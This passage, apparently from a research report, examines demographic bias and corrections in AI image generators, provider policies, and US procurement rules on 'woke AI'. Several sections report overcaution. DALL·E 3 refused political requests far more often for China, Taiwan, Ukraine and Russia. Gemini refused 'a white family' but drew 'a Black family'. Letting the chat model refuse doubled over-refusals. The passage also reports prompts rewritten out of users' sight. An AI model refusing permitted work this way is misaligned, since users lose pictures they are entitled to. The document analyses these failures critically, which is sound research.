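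Average flattening scores also rose, from 0.75 to 0.86 with SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 with FLUX.2. These scores can't be compared with the earlier ones for text. Some exceed 1, which is impossible for an average of two shares, so the calculation for images must have differed from the published formula.

The pairs differed only in the text, so the experiment is strong evidence that rewriting can cause stereotyped pictures. It is weaker evidence about the commercial products, since OpenAI and Google use neither of the image models tested. A more direct test could use the versions of Imagen that let developers switch off the rewriter.

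Urman and colleagues added a smaller test on Switzerland to cover a country where English isn't the main language. They compared translated requests, English requests ending with "in Switzerland", and rewritten versions of the English requests. Rewriting moved the pictures away from the default scene even when the language stayed the same, and it added fondue and lederhosen.

Their paper's new contribution is the controlled comparison. It calls the rewriter a "previously undocumented" source of such bias, which is a slight overstatement because OpenAI's DALL·E 3 system card and the earlier study of nationalities had both pointed to the problem.

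### Refusals that depend on the country

The same 8,960 requests exposed a form of erasure. Imagen 4 produced a picture for every one of them. DALL·E 3 refused some, almost all of them about politics, and its refusal rate for that subject varied greatly by place:

| Place and language of the request | Political requests refused |
|---|---|
| China, in Chinese | 72% |
| Taiwan, in Chinese | 66% |
| Ukraine, in Ukrainian | 52% |
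| Russia, in Russian | 50% |
| English-speaking places | Under 17% |

A user in Taipei who wanted a picture for an article on local politics would usually have got nothing, while a user in London would usually have got one. A filter for sensitive political topics could cause this difference even if nobody intended to exclude Taiwan. GPT Image 1.5 refused less often, at most 20% of the time for any subject, and its refusals were not strongly concentrated on particular places.

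Urman and colleagues could do this work only because the three systems returned their rewritten prompts to developers. They had planned to include a system from Elon Musk's xAI, which also rewrites requests. But around March 2026, before they could collect the data, xAI's API began returning an empty field instead of the rewritten prompt.

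## Corrections that read the request or change the model

A rewriter produces text that someone can inspect. In many newer open models, though, a language model serves as the text encoder, so it shapes the picture without writing any new text. Park and colleagues tested whether this design affects who appears in the pictures, in a study published in December 2025 and revised in 2026.

The study used 1,024 requests in four sets of 256. The first set names only an occupation, such as "a botanist". The second adds one attribute ("an Asian botanist"), the third also adds an activity, and the fourth consists of long descriptions that a language model wrote from the occupation alone. Eight models generated ten images for each request. Four of the models had older encoders, and the other four had a language model.

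Another model then classified the people by gender, age, ethnicity and appearance. The resulting bias score runs from 0, when every category is equally common, to 1, when everyone falls into the same category. The score excluded any attribute stated in the request.

The systems with a language model were more skewed on average in all four sets. This is suggestive at best, because the eight models also differ in training data and design. The ranking also depends partly on the classifier. When GPT-4o classified the pictures, FLUX.1 Kontext, which has an older encoder, scored 0.886, while SANA1.5, which has a language model, scored 0.859.

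Removing the default system prompt is a cleaner test because nothing else changes. When Park and colleagues did this with two models, the average bias score fell in both, but only by about 0.01. The system prompt therefore adds some skew, but most of the skew remains without it.

### FairPro: a new instruction for each request

Deleting the system prompt can also make a model worse at following requests. Park and colleagues' remedy, FairPro, replaces it:

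1. The language model receives the user's request and an instruction to look for stereotypes, cultural assumptions and a lack of diversity that the usual system prompt might produce.
2. It writes a new system prompt meant to avoid those problems.
3. The encoder processes the user's original words under the new system prompt, and the image generator works as before.

In the formula e = f(u; s), the system prompt s now depends on the request u. FairPro needs no training, but it works only with an encoder that can follow instructions.

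| Measure | Qwen-Image | SANA1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias score, default system prompt | 0.902 | 0.876 |
| Bias score, no system prompt | 0.890 | 0.867 |
| Bias score, FairPro | 0.844 | 0.790 |
| GenEval score, default | 0.877 | 0.785 |
| GenEval score, FairPro | 0.874 | 0.784 |
| Usual time to generate | about 35 s | about 7 s |
| Time FairPro adds | 1.6 s | 1.6 s |

FairPro barely reduced quality as measured by GenEval, which tests how well pictures match detailed requests. It increased running time by about 5% for Qwen-Image and 23% for SANA1.5.

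The bias scores make the models seem more biased than they are. Park and colleagues used three gender categories and treated equal shares of all three as the ideal, so a model that drew half men and half women would still score about 0.5. For gender alone, FairPro lowered Qwen-Image's score from 0.925 to 0.816. If nobody fell into the third category, that is roughly a change from a 95–5 split to an 87–13 split. Even after this improvement, a user who asked for four pictures would often see four people of the same sex.

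On the plain occupations, FairPro, which reads the request, lowered the bias score in both models, while a fixed instruction to be fair raised it slightly. Using the same procedure to rewrite the user's request instead of the system prompt barely helped.

That last result seems to contradict DivBench, where a context-aware rewriter did best. But the DivBench rewriter specified a sex and an ethnicity, while in Park and colleagues' example "a doctor" became "a healthcare professional in diverse settings", which still leaves the doctor's sex and ethnicity unspecified.

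Park and colleagues designed FairPro to vary only what the user left open, and in their sample pictures "a male art teacher" stays male. But their instruction to the language model calls for "accurate" and "globally inclusive" descriptions without mentioning attributes that the user or history has settled. The model has to infer that it should leave those attributes unchanged, as with ChatGPT's old diversity clause.

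Their scores can't show how often that inference fails. Half of the 1,024 requests specify an attribute, but the bias score excludes the specified attribute, so generating a female art teacher instead of the male one would not have changed it. FairPro also sets no proportions. Its evaluation compares results with equal shares, but the mix a user gets depends on what the language model writes.

### Steering the picture as it forms

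Other methods leave the text alone and intervene while the image model removes noise. An early example is *Fair Diffusion* (2023). In simplified form, it adds a term to the guidance formula:

ŝ = s₀ + ω(s₁ − s₀) + γ

The first two terms pull the picture toward the request, as usual. The new term, γ, pulls it toward a second text such as "female person". When the software recognizes an occupation in the request, it picks a sex at random and applies the matching text. The operator writes these texts and sets the odds of each sex being picked.

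The method needs no training but relies on a list of occupations. Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* that the method can't help with occupations missing from the list.

Fair Diffusion can also override the gender stated in a prompt. When Gaintseva and colleagues applied it to Stable Diffusion 1.5, only 29% of the pictures of "a male pilot" showed men. When they applied it to Stable Diffusion 2, 57% of the pictures of "a female doctor" showed women. Without the correction, both models showed the requested gender about 99% of the time for these prompts.

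Their own method, EquiSteer, avoids most such errors by checking inside the model whether the request already specifies a gender. At the first denoising step, the software measures how strongly the model's internal numbers point in a "male" or "female" direction. If the measurement is above a threshold, the software leaves the picture alone. The threshold is halfway between the average for requests like "a cleaner" and the average for requests like "a male cleaner".

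The check applies to the whole picture, so if a user asks for a male doctor and a nurse, the word "male" can switch off the correction for the nurse too. Gaintseva and colleagues suggest checking each person separately.

Some newer methods steer a batch of pictures together. *Debias Anything* (d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi, 2026) lets the operator describe the attributes in ordinary words and then guides the batch toward chosen proportions. It adds a second term to keep the pictures varied in other ways, because many corrections make pictures more alike. Batch methods can't balance proportions when a user asks for only one picture.

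### Fine-tuning toward a target

Shen and colleagues changed the model itself. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on requests for 1,000 occupations until its pictures approached a chosen mix of people. Each training round works as follows:

1. The model draws a batch of pictures for one request.
2. A classifier estimates the group each person belongs to.
3. The software assigns each picture a target group, so that the batch would match the chosen mix with as little change as possible.
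4. Training adjusts the model to make each person look more like the assigned group.

For step 3, suppose the target is half women, and the model draws four firefighters to whom the classifier gives a 2%, 5%, 10% and 40% chance of being women. The software considers random groups of four people drawn from a population with that split and gives the "woman" labels to the pictures that already look most female.

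The 40% picture gets a "woman" label whenever the random group contains at least one woman, which happens 15 times in 16. The 2% picture gets a "man" label equally often. The two in between get their more likely label 11 times in 16, or 69%. Shen and colleagues discarded labels below 80% when they corrected for sex, so this round would push the first and last pictures toward their labels and leave the other two alone. In their batches of 24, the same rule would label ten pictures "woman" and ten "man" and skip four.

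The quantity that training reduces is

L = L_align + λ₁L_image + λ₂L_face

L_align is large when the classifier's predictions differ from the assigned labels. L_image penalizes differences from the image the original model would have generated from the same noise, and L_face penalizes unrealistic faces. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance among the three terms.

The method worked well on 50 occupations that were not in the training set. Correcting sex and race together cut the average gap between the shares of men and women from 67 percentage points to 16, roughly from an 84–16 split to 58–42. Training took about 48 hours on eight A100 processors, but generating a picture afterward should take no longer than before.

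The developer chooses the target mix, but can only set shares for groups that the classifier can reliably tell apart. Shen and colleagues merged white, Middle Eastern and Latino people into one of four racial groups because their classifier couldn't reliably distinguish some groups. An "even" mix in their experiment therefore gives Indian people the same share as those three groups combined.

A model can also learn to exploit the classifier's errors. When Shen and colleagues trained the network that generates the image, it sometimes produced people whom the classifier counted as one sex but human viewers would see as the other. They recommend training the text encoder instead.

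### FairFlow for newer models

Many steering methods depend on parts that newer image models lack. In models such as FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3, text and image pass through the same layers and influence each other at every step. *FAIRFLOW* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts steering to this design.

The researchers first looked for the layers that most affect the depicted person's sex or race. They ran a model twice from the same noise, with requests that differed only in the person's sex or race. Then they copied one layer's output from the second run into the first and checked whether the first picture came to resemble the second. The effect peaked at four layers in FLUX.1-dev, and they picked out six in Stable Diffusion 3.

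For each of these layers, they trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that moves the picture from one group toward another. The provider adds the vectors during roughly the first third of the denoising:

ĥ = h + αc

Here h is the layer's output, c is the vector and α is the strength. The provider sets the mix of people by choosing how often to apply each vector.

Chen and colleagues tested FairFlow on 100 occupations, with six pictures for each. On their fairness score, where 1 means perfect balance, FairFlow raised FLUX.1-dev from 0.084 to 0.600 for sex and from 0.164 to 0.489 for race. With two sexes, the first change is equivalent to moving from a 96–4 split to 70–30. The pictures lost a little quality. On Stable Diffusion 3, the method added 0.056 seconds per picture, compared with 6 seconds for Fair Diffusion.

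They also found that in Stable Diffusion 3, the internal representation of a neutral request drifts toward the stereotype early in generation, apparently because the emerging picture influences it. Correcting the text beforehand may therefore not be enough. Still, Chen and colleagues' version of Fair Diffusion, which they classify as a prompt-level method, scored 0.464 for race on FLUX.1-dev, nearly as high as FairFlow.

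A stronger correction did not always help. When sex and race were corrected together in Stable Diffusion 3, a higher α reduced the fairness score from 0.494 to 0.336 and visibly damaged the pictures.

Chen and colleagues cite Google's pause of Gemini as a reason for their work, but they don't report testing FairFlow on the error that caused the pause. They write that FairFlow is meant for underspecified requests, not for requests that depend on facts or state an attribute. A provider would therefore have to add something like EquiSteer's check before using FairFlow in a product.

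### Whether deeper correction avoids overshooting

Correcting the model itself may not prevent the overshoot seen with superficial fixes such as hidden words and rewriting rules. Gaintseva and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5 allow a direct comparison. The table adds two methods to those above: Unified Concept Editing, which alters some of the model's weights, and TEI, which adjusts only the text embedding.

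| Method | What it changes | Average distance from an even split, open requests | "Female" respected | "Male" respected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Nothing | 40.3 points | 100% | 99.1% |
| Fair Diffusion | The denoising steps | 16.7 points | 90.9% | 47.1% |
| TEI | The text embedding | 16.7 points | 99.1% | 96.5% |
| Fine-tuning (Shen and colleagues) | The model | 26.4 points | 98.3% | 94.8% |
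| Unified Concept Editing | The model | 40.0 points | 99.0% | 87.3% |

When the prompt said "male", fine-tuning produced men about twice as often as Fair Diffusion did. This is limited evidence for deeper correction, because fine-tuning also corrected the open requests less, and a weaker correction is less likely to override the user. TEI matched Fair Diffusion's improvement and rarely overrode the user, without changing the image model. Unified Concept Editing changed the model and hardly improved the open requests, yet 46% of its pictures of "a male nurse" no longer showed men.

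Depth therefore doesn't explain which methods overshoot. EquiSteer, which checks the request first, did better than any corrected version in the table on open requests and on requests that included the word "male".

A model trained toward the wrong target will also make mistakes. To demonstrate control over age, Shen and colleagues trained a version so that 25% of the people it drew in every occupation would be older, meaning roughly 40 and up. One of their test occupations was "senator". The original model had drawn only older senators, which is close to the truth in the United States, but under the new target, three in four would be younger. They presented this as a demonstration and not as an ideal, but the training still put a rule that ignores context into the model's weights.

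Training can also disturb attributes left out of the target. Correcting sex and race reduced the share of older faces from 20% to 15%, and Shen and colleagues restored it only by adding age to the target. Correcting race alone widened the gap between men and women from 67 to 74 points. *LightFair* (2025) suggests that over-correction may move a model's bias from one attribute to another.

Corrections can also change parts of the image other than the person. When Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) used the request "face of successful man with his house" in *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions*, two earlier methods, including Unified Concept Editing, changed the house as well as the man's race. Working inside the model therefore does not prevent the kind of background change that could also occur when a word was added to a DALL·E 3 prompt.

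Mistakes in the model are slower to fix. A provider can delete a rule from a system prompt, and one that uses FairFlow can change the proportions by applying its vectors more or less often. Fine-tuning requires another training run for each new target, though Shen and colleagues narrowed the difference by training a small add-on that a provider can detach or replace.

The main advantage of a model-level correction is that, like reweighted training data, it works in every product that uses the model. For a model that anyone can download, this may be the only correction that reaches most users, although they can remove it too.

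None of this technical work determines the right mix. *FairGen* (2025) describes a steering method that can follow any preset distribution, but explicitly does not define which distribution is fair. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) lets the user choose equal shares, real-world statistics or their own mix.

The software in *Who Defines Fairness?* then writes prompts to match the chosen mix and records the target. In one example, the target for doctors is 55.2% white, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other. A language model supplies these figures, so they could be wrong, but anyone can check them against employment statistics and then count the doctors in the pictures. With a steering vector or a changed weight, outsiders have no such figures to check unless the provider publishes its target.

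## Published policies, political pressure and the choice of target

Before a provider can correct a default, it has to choose a target, which is the mix of people it wants images to show when a request doesn't specify. If someone in the United States asked for 1,000 pictures of "a doctor", the number of Asian doctors would depend heavily on the target.

| Target | Asian doctors in 1,000 pictures |
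|---|---|
| Equal shares for the five racial groups of the US Census | 200 |
| The world's population | More than 500 |
| The population of the user's country | About 65 |
| The actual US medical workforce | About 200 |
| A deliberate ideal | Whatever the provider chooses |
| The user's stated preference | Whatever the user asks for |

Equal shares and the actual workforce agree here only by coincidence, since for Black doctors they are far apart.

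Giving each group an equal share keeps small groups visible, but the result depends on how the provider defines the groups. In its 2025 tests, OpenAI used seven racial categories, three of them Asian. If each of those seven had an equal share, 429 of the 1,000 doctors would be Asian instead of 200.

A world-population target doesn't favour any one country, but it produces a mix of doctors that few people would find in their local hospital. Matching the user's country avoids that problem but makes small minorities rare. If 65 in 1,000 of the doctors pictured were Asian, about three-quarters of four-picture sets would include no Asian doctor.

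Workforce statistics give the most accurate picture of a profession, including the effects of past exclusion, but no such statistics exist for "a happy person". A provider might instead aim for an ideal, such as showing women as half of all surgeons in the hope that girls will see the job as open to them. Women are about 15% of practising American surgeons. A user's stated preference is a good guide, but someone who types only "a doctor" hasn't stated one.

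Statistics can show whether a system hits its target, but choosing the target is a value judgment.

### OpenAI's changing target

OpenAI has described its aim for demographic representation differently almost every time. The leaked instructions in the table are less certain than the published documents because OpenAI never confirmed them.

| Date | Document | Target for underspecified requests |
|---|---|---|
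| July 2022 | Announcement about DALL·E 2 | The world's population |
| October 2023 | DALL·E 3 system card | No fixed mix, and possibly no match with any culture or region |
| October 2023 | Leaked ChatGPT instructions | Choices "grounded in reality", but unbiased where bias had been common |
| December 2023 | Leaked ChatGPT instructions | Equal probability for every descent |
| March 2025 | Addendum to the GPT-4o system card | A range that suits the context, and eventually the user's location |

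In the 2025 addendum, OpenAI wrote that its measurements did not imply a single "correct" balance of gender or race. It wanted the model to show a relevant range of people "rather than defaulting exclusively to the most common demographics". Users could override the default by naming attributes in the request or through their personalization settings. Its "eventual goal" was to make output "more localized to any one user's particular location".

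That goal conflicts with the way OpenAI planned to measure progress. The company said it would work to raise gender entropy, which is highest when every category is equally common. It was therefore counting any move toward an even split as an improvement, regardless of what it said about an ideal balance. This hardly matters for gender, since most countries have about as many women as men.

It matters a great deal for race. In a country where 95% of people belong to one of OpenAI's seven categories, a generator that matched the population exactly would score at most about 0.15 for entropy on race. OpenAI's 4o image generation had already scored 0.36 for individuals. If OpenAI used the same measure to judge localised output, matching that country's population would look like a decline.

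Localisation also requires choosing between the user's location and the one in the prompt. A user in Tokyo who asks for a street in Reykjavik presumably wants Icelanders. Local detail can also easily become cliché, as when the rewriters put a koala beside an Australian politician. OpenAI hasn't explained how it would avoid these problems, and its 2026 system cards for image generation don't mention the goal.

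### Jang's case for narrower refusals

A provider's policy on refusals also affects who can appear in images. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, published *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025) in the week that 4o image generation launched. In it, Jang describes a move from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to more precise rules aimed at preventing real-world harm.

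Jang argues that people who work at an AI lab shouldn't be "the arbiters" of what others may create, because they can't foresee everything that users will want to make. They also tend to weigh possible harms more heavily than ordinary benefits. The small benefits of things like jokes and family pictures add up, even though each seems trivial next to an imagined worst case. The losses from a refusal also go unseen, because the pictures and ideas it prevents never exist.

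In the essay's most relevant example, the model had previously refused requests to change physical traits, such as "make this person's eyes look moreAsian" and "make this person heavier". Jang thought these refusals implied that the traits themselves were offensive. OpenAI's staff had tried to separate their own discomfort from the likelihood of harm.

Such refusals are a mild form of erasure, because they treat an ordinary feature of many people's faces or bodies as unfit to depict. But the same words can come from someone correcting a portrait of a relative or from someone mocking a classmate. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that some bullying would be apparent only to its target. A narrower rule therefore leads to fewer insulting refusals but less protection against bullying, and Jang didn't publish figures on either.

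Other changes in March 2025 affected people as well:

- **Public figures:** OpenAI stopped blocking adult public figures in general and let them opt out instead. Drawing the named person avoids the errors that DALL·E 3's generic substitutes could introduce.
- **Hate symbols:** The model could show a swastika in a critical, educational or neutral context. A total ban, Jang argued, could erase meaningful discussion.
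- **Children:** Users could generate realistic pictures of children under strict rules, but couldn't edit uploaded photographs of them. Google's relaunch of Gemini's images of people seven months earlier had excluded minors altogether.

### What the refusal scores measured

OpenAI's system card quantified the downside of refusing too much. It compared a setup that only filtered requests and finished images with one in which the chat model could also refuse. The table converts the published scores into failure rates.

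| Test set | Unsafe results, filters only | Unsafe results, with chat refusals | Over-refusals, filters only | Over-refusals, with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations by outside testers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Conversations generated by software | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Outside testers: violent, abusive or hateful images | 8.6% | 4.8% | 8.3% | 20.5% |
| Outside testers: erotic images | 2.9% | 2.1% | 8.8% | 11.6% |

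In deliberately difficult conversations involving violent, abusive and hateful images, letting the chat model refuse cut unsafe results by almost half but more than doubled over-refusals. Pictures for history lessons most resemble propaganda in this category, so it is also the hardest test of Jang's narrower rules. On requests that resembled ordinary use, over-refusals stayed below 1% in both setups.

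The scores don't show whether the policy change worked, because OpenAI published no comparable figures for DALL·E 3. It also didn't report separate results for edits to physical traits or for different ethnic groups, so a system that accepted requests for "a Black family" and refused requests for "a white family", as Gemini did in 2024, could have received the same scores. Detecting that failure requires testing pairs of requests that differ only in the group they name.

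### What OpenAI stopped publishing in 2026

Besides the refusal scores, OpenAI's 2025 addendum contained tables on gender, race, skin tone and historical accuracy. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, dated 21 April, has no section on demographic bias and no over-refusal score. The card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, dated 8 September, also has neither.

OpenAI may have kept testing and reported mainly what was new, since it says that each version's safeguards build on those of the previous one. It also had a good reason to retire the history test, because 4o had scored 97% on it. That reason doesn't apply to the default mix of people. OpenAI had called 4o's output predominantly male and promised to improve it "in the coming months", but readers of the 2026 cards can't tell whether it did.

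The missing over-refusal score matters because OpenAI's safety measure didn't penalize refusals. For Images 2.0, OpenAI ran 3,112 requests designed to produce forbidden pictures and reported that 99.1% had a safe outcome. A blocked picture counted as safe, so a system that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Jang's essay quotes a colleague, Jason Kwon, as saying that "the safest model is the one that refuses everything", but that this isn't what models are for.

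The card for Images 2.5 is somewhat more informative because it counts harmless pictures and blocked requests separately. In the hate category, the share of requests that ended in a harmless picture rose from 82.7% to 87.7% with one of the two new models, and the share that were blocked fell from 16.9% to 11.9%. But the requests were all attempts to break the rules, so the result is only weak evidence of how innocent requests are treated.

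Google's public position is also hard to check. Its 2024 promise to keep Gemini's users in control means that Gemini should follow a prompt that names a demographic attribute, but doesn't specify what Gemini should draw when the prompt names none.

### The US order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order on the AI that government agencies buy. It begins with the case of a major model that changed the race or sex of "the Pope, the Founding Fathers, and Vikings" in pictures. Gizmodo's *Can MechaHitler Pass Trump's Anti-Woke AI Test* calls this an apparent reference to Gemini, and the three examples match the ones that spread online in February 2024.

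The order attributes the errors to training that put diversity requirements ahead of accuracy. Google had admitted tuning Gemini to show a range of people, but said the historical errors came from cases it had failed to consider. The public record doesn't establish that anyone at Google knowingly accepted historical errors for the sake of diversity.

The order also cites "another AI model" that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of people of other races. This closely resembles Fox Business's test of Gemini itself, so the two examples may describe the same product.

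Agencies may buy only language models developed according to two principles:

1. **Truth-seeking:** A model must answer factual requests truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, and acknowledge uncertainty.
2. **Ideological neutrality:** A model must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", short for diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

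The order's opening example is about images, but its binding rules mainly cover text, because it defines a language model as one that generates "natural-language responses". Each agency decides whether to apply the principles to other kinds of AI, after considering factors that the White House budget office specifies.

Vendors can satisfy the transparency part of the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. If the same principles applied to image generators, secretly adding words to prompts, as DALL·E 2 did, would presumably be harder to defend than using a published diversity rule. But a published rule could still produce inaccurate pictures, such as female popes in a history lesson.

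The principles offer little help with "a doctor", because historical accuracy can settle who the Founding Fathers were but not which doctors to draw. The order's definition of DEI includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation", which implies that an unmanipulated mix exists. DALL·E 2 gives reason to doubt this, because OpenAI's filters had removed women from the training data before anyone tried to put them back. Leaving the default alone would also have meant keeping the result of an engineering decision.

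### From the order to contracts

The budget office issued its guidance on 11 December 2025. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, repeats the two principles but omits the words "such as DEI". It turns them mostly into a duty to supply documents. Every vendor of a language model must provide:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card
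- guidance for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

For more sensitive uses, an agency can also ask about system prompts, content filters and the results of bias tests. Vought mentions image generators only on the last page, where he tells agencies to apply the guidance to them "where practicable". Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the guidance lapses in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

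The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, calls the guidance "relatively limited" because it doesn't ban any particular model. The firm still considers it the federal government's most significant regulation of AI up to that point, since the government is the world's largest buyer. A critique in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, objects that vendors can evaluate themselves and that existing contracts get a "free pass". The second objection is a little too strong, because Vought tells agencies to amend existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before using an option to extend them.

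The Department of Energy's version of the policy, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (May 2026), contains a clause for AI contracts that requires contractors to test for "systematic ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias". Where feasible, they should use prompt pairs, which are requests identical except for one detail. A pair such as "a white family" and "a Black family" would have exposed Gemini's uneven refusals. But demographic bias could just as well describe a system that draws only men as engineers, so the department could find fault with either error if it applied the clause to an image generator.

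The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, changed its mind several times in 2026:

- In March, its draft required contractors to make commercial efforts to follow the principles. The June draft dropped that qualification and simply required compliance, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*.
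- In August, Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies criticizing the draft, and the principles were one of the industry's main concerns, as Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports.
- The final clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan or ideological judgments. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, explains that contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to build models that answer factual requests accurately. The government keeps the right to test for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend a model at any time.

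The clause took effect on 19 October. According to Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), it covers language models, chatbots and similar products that handle government data. The clause doesn't list image generators, though it could cover a chatbot that also makes pictures.

By contrast, the Pentagon called compliance with the White House directives mandatory a day later, in a memo of 20 October that supplied standard contract language (Harper 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). At the end of 2026, the order remains in force, but its requirements for vendors depend on which agency is buying.

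### Disagreement over the order and over Gemini

Critics of the order expect it to affect more than government contracts. AP News' *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025) says it encourages technology companies to censor their chatbots. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calls the order an attempt to "strong-arm" companies and argues that the administration's policy also targets measures against racial and gender bias, a problem developers have struggled with for more than a decade. Gizmodo points out that the order doesn't mention the biases against people of colour that many models display.

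The order describes over-diversification as a threat to reliable AI but does not mention under-diversification, so a cautious vendor could conclude that correcting an image generator's narrow default is riskier than leaving it alone. No company has said publicly that it changed an image generator for this reason.

The order is based on the view that Gemini's errors reflected ideology, as Google's critics and some former employees had argued since February 2024. Similar errors at Adobe and Meta weaken that explanation. A company can also deliberately diversify its pictures without intending the effect on a picture of the Founding Fathers.

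In a 2024 essay for *Time*, Margaret Mitchell, the former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, argued that Gemini's failure came from too little ethical work rather than too much. In Mitchell's view, developers should think through a system's foreseeable uses before releasing it, including unintended ones, and consider who each use would affect.

Foreseeable uses of an image generator include a history worksheet, which needs historically accurate people; a hospital leaflet, which needs a range of people; a novel about a female pope, which needs the pope as described; and racist propaganda, which the generator should refuse to make. No single diversity rule can handle all four. Mitchell's approach would probably have caught the problems with the Vikings and the popes, because requests for them were easy to foresee. It is less useful for choosing the mix of doctors in the leaflet, because people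 who agree about the use can still disagree about the target mix.

### An interface that shows competing interpretations

Another proposal is to show users the disagreement instead of looking for one correct default. Shaw, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Agonistic Image Generation: Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention*, base their design on the political philosopher Chantal Mouffe's theory of agonistic pluralism. It holds that conflict over meaning is a permanent part of democracy, and that institutions should give it a productive outlet instead of trying to end it.

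They doubt that anyone can cleanly separate requests that should produce diverse images from those that shouldn't. Their example is the musical *Hamilton*, which won wide praise for casting people of colour as the Founding Fathers. The comparison is imperfect because a theatre audience knows the casting is deliberate, while a Gemini user received the pictures in answer to a plain request. But it does show that the same image can be welcome in one context and misleading in another.

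Their test interface works as follows:

1. A language model identifies the subject of the request and finds 50 related Wikipedia pages, of which it keeps 40.
2. The software ranks these by controversy, measured as the number of edits divided by the number of different editors, and keeps the top 20.
3. The language model writes interpretations based on sections of these pages, aiming to challenge what an average person would picture.
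4. The user reads an interpretation and the reason for it, waits three seconds, and can then accept or edit it. Only then does the system make the full set of pictures.

One participant asked for an image of the signing of the Declaration of Independence and expected to see white men around a table. When the interface suggested Haiti's declaration, the participant realized they had not specified a country.

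The study compared this design with three others, all using the same image model. One generated images from the request as written, another suggested more detailed versions of the request, and the third rewrote it without telling the user, using the diversity clause that users had extracted from ChatGPT. Each of the 29 participants, all students at one American university, built a collage of ten pictures on a subject and then tried to improve it with each of the other interfaces.

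| Result | Plain request | Hidden diversity rule | Suggested details | Competing interpretations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures replaced, on average | Starting collage | 1.7 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Added pictures that matched what the user already had in mind | 98% | 95% | 90% | 67% |

Participants felt less in control with the hidden rule than with no rule. They also cited diversity slightly less often as a reason for choosing a picture, although the rule's only purpose was to produce diversity. Several rejected its pictures as inaccurate. One said the people in scenes of the Chinese Communist Revolution looked like "modern people" placed in the wrong period. Others liked the rule when it suited the subject, as with a varied crowd worshipping Jesus.

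This is direct evidence that people dislike having their requests changed without their knowledge, and it fits the complaints about DALL·E 3 and Gemini. The case for showing controversies is weaker, because the interface with competing interpretations scored no higher on control and appropriateness than the one that only suggested details. Much of the benefit may come from letting users see and choose the wording, which a provider could offer without Wikipedia research.

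The comparison also wasn't entirely even, because the hidden rule ran on GPT-3.5 while the interfaces with suggestions relied mainly on the stronger GPT-4o. Some of the inaccurate pictures may therefore reflect a weaker rewriter. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that novelty may have influenced the participants and that Wikipedia has its own biases. They set out to measure reflection, but a user who needs one picture of a doctor for a leaflet may not want to reflect, so the system still needs a default for that user.

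### Whether complaints cause the swings

Since 2022, developers have often added diversity rules after complaints about white, male defaults, then retreated after complaints about those rules. The complaints are documented as the cause of these changes in far fewer cases.

| Change | What the record shows | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI adds hidden words to DALL·E 2 requests, July 2022 | Testers had reported narrow defaults, and OpenAI said it wanted more diverse pictures | How much the reports influenced the decision |
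| OpenAI drops ChatGPT's diversity clause, winter 2023–24 | The clause is missing from later copies of the instructions | The reason |
| Google pauses Gemini's images of people, February 2024 | Google acknowledged the historical errors and said it was pausing to fix them | How far public anger, beyond the errors themselves, determined the length of the pause |
| Meta's Imagine draws more accurate Founding Fathers, March 2024 | The pictures changed within days of a critical article | That Meta changed the system in response |
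| OpenAI's 2026 system cards omit demographic results | The omission follows the US order | Any connection between the two |

The clearest case of a complaint about one error leading to another is Google's decision to stop Gemini from generating images of people for six months after users objected to false diversity. OpenAI's removal of the diversity clause could not have been a response to the Gemini controversy, because it happened before the controversy began. Some errors had nothing to do with complaints. For example, OpenAI's filters removed images of women from DALL·E 2's training data because the company wanted less sexual material.

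Complaints don't always seem to push a company toward the opposite error, or even away from the original one. Two years after customers first complained about unwanted diversity in Adobe Firefly's images, Firefly still drew the widest range of people in the DivBench tests and made the most errors on fixed attributes.

About 96% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image's pictures show white faces. It is unclear whether this reflects a retreat after 2024, because nobody had run the same requests on the earlier Gemini and Google hasn't said that it weakened its diversity tuning. A simple return to the old default also wouldn't explain why the new one is overwhelmingly female.

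Political pressure is a plausible reason why OpenAI's 2026 system cards don't report on demographics, since figures on race and gender could attract criticism from either side. But the cards also omit over-refusal scores, which the order gave companies no reason to hide. If anything, the order's complaint about a model that refused to celebrate white people gave companies a reason to publish good scores. A general change in what OpenAI includes in its system cards would explain both omissions.
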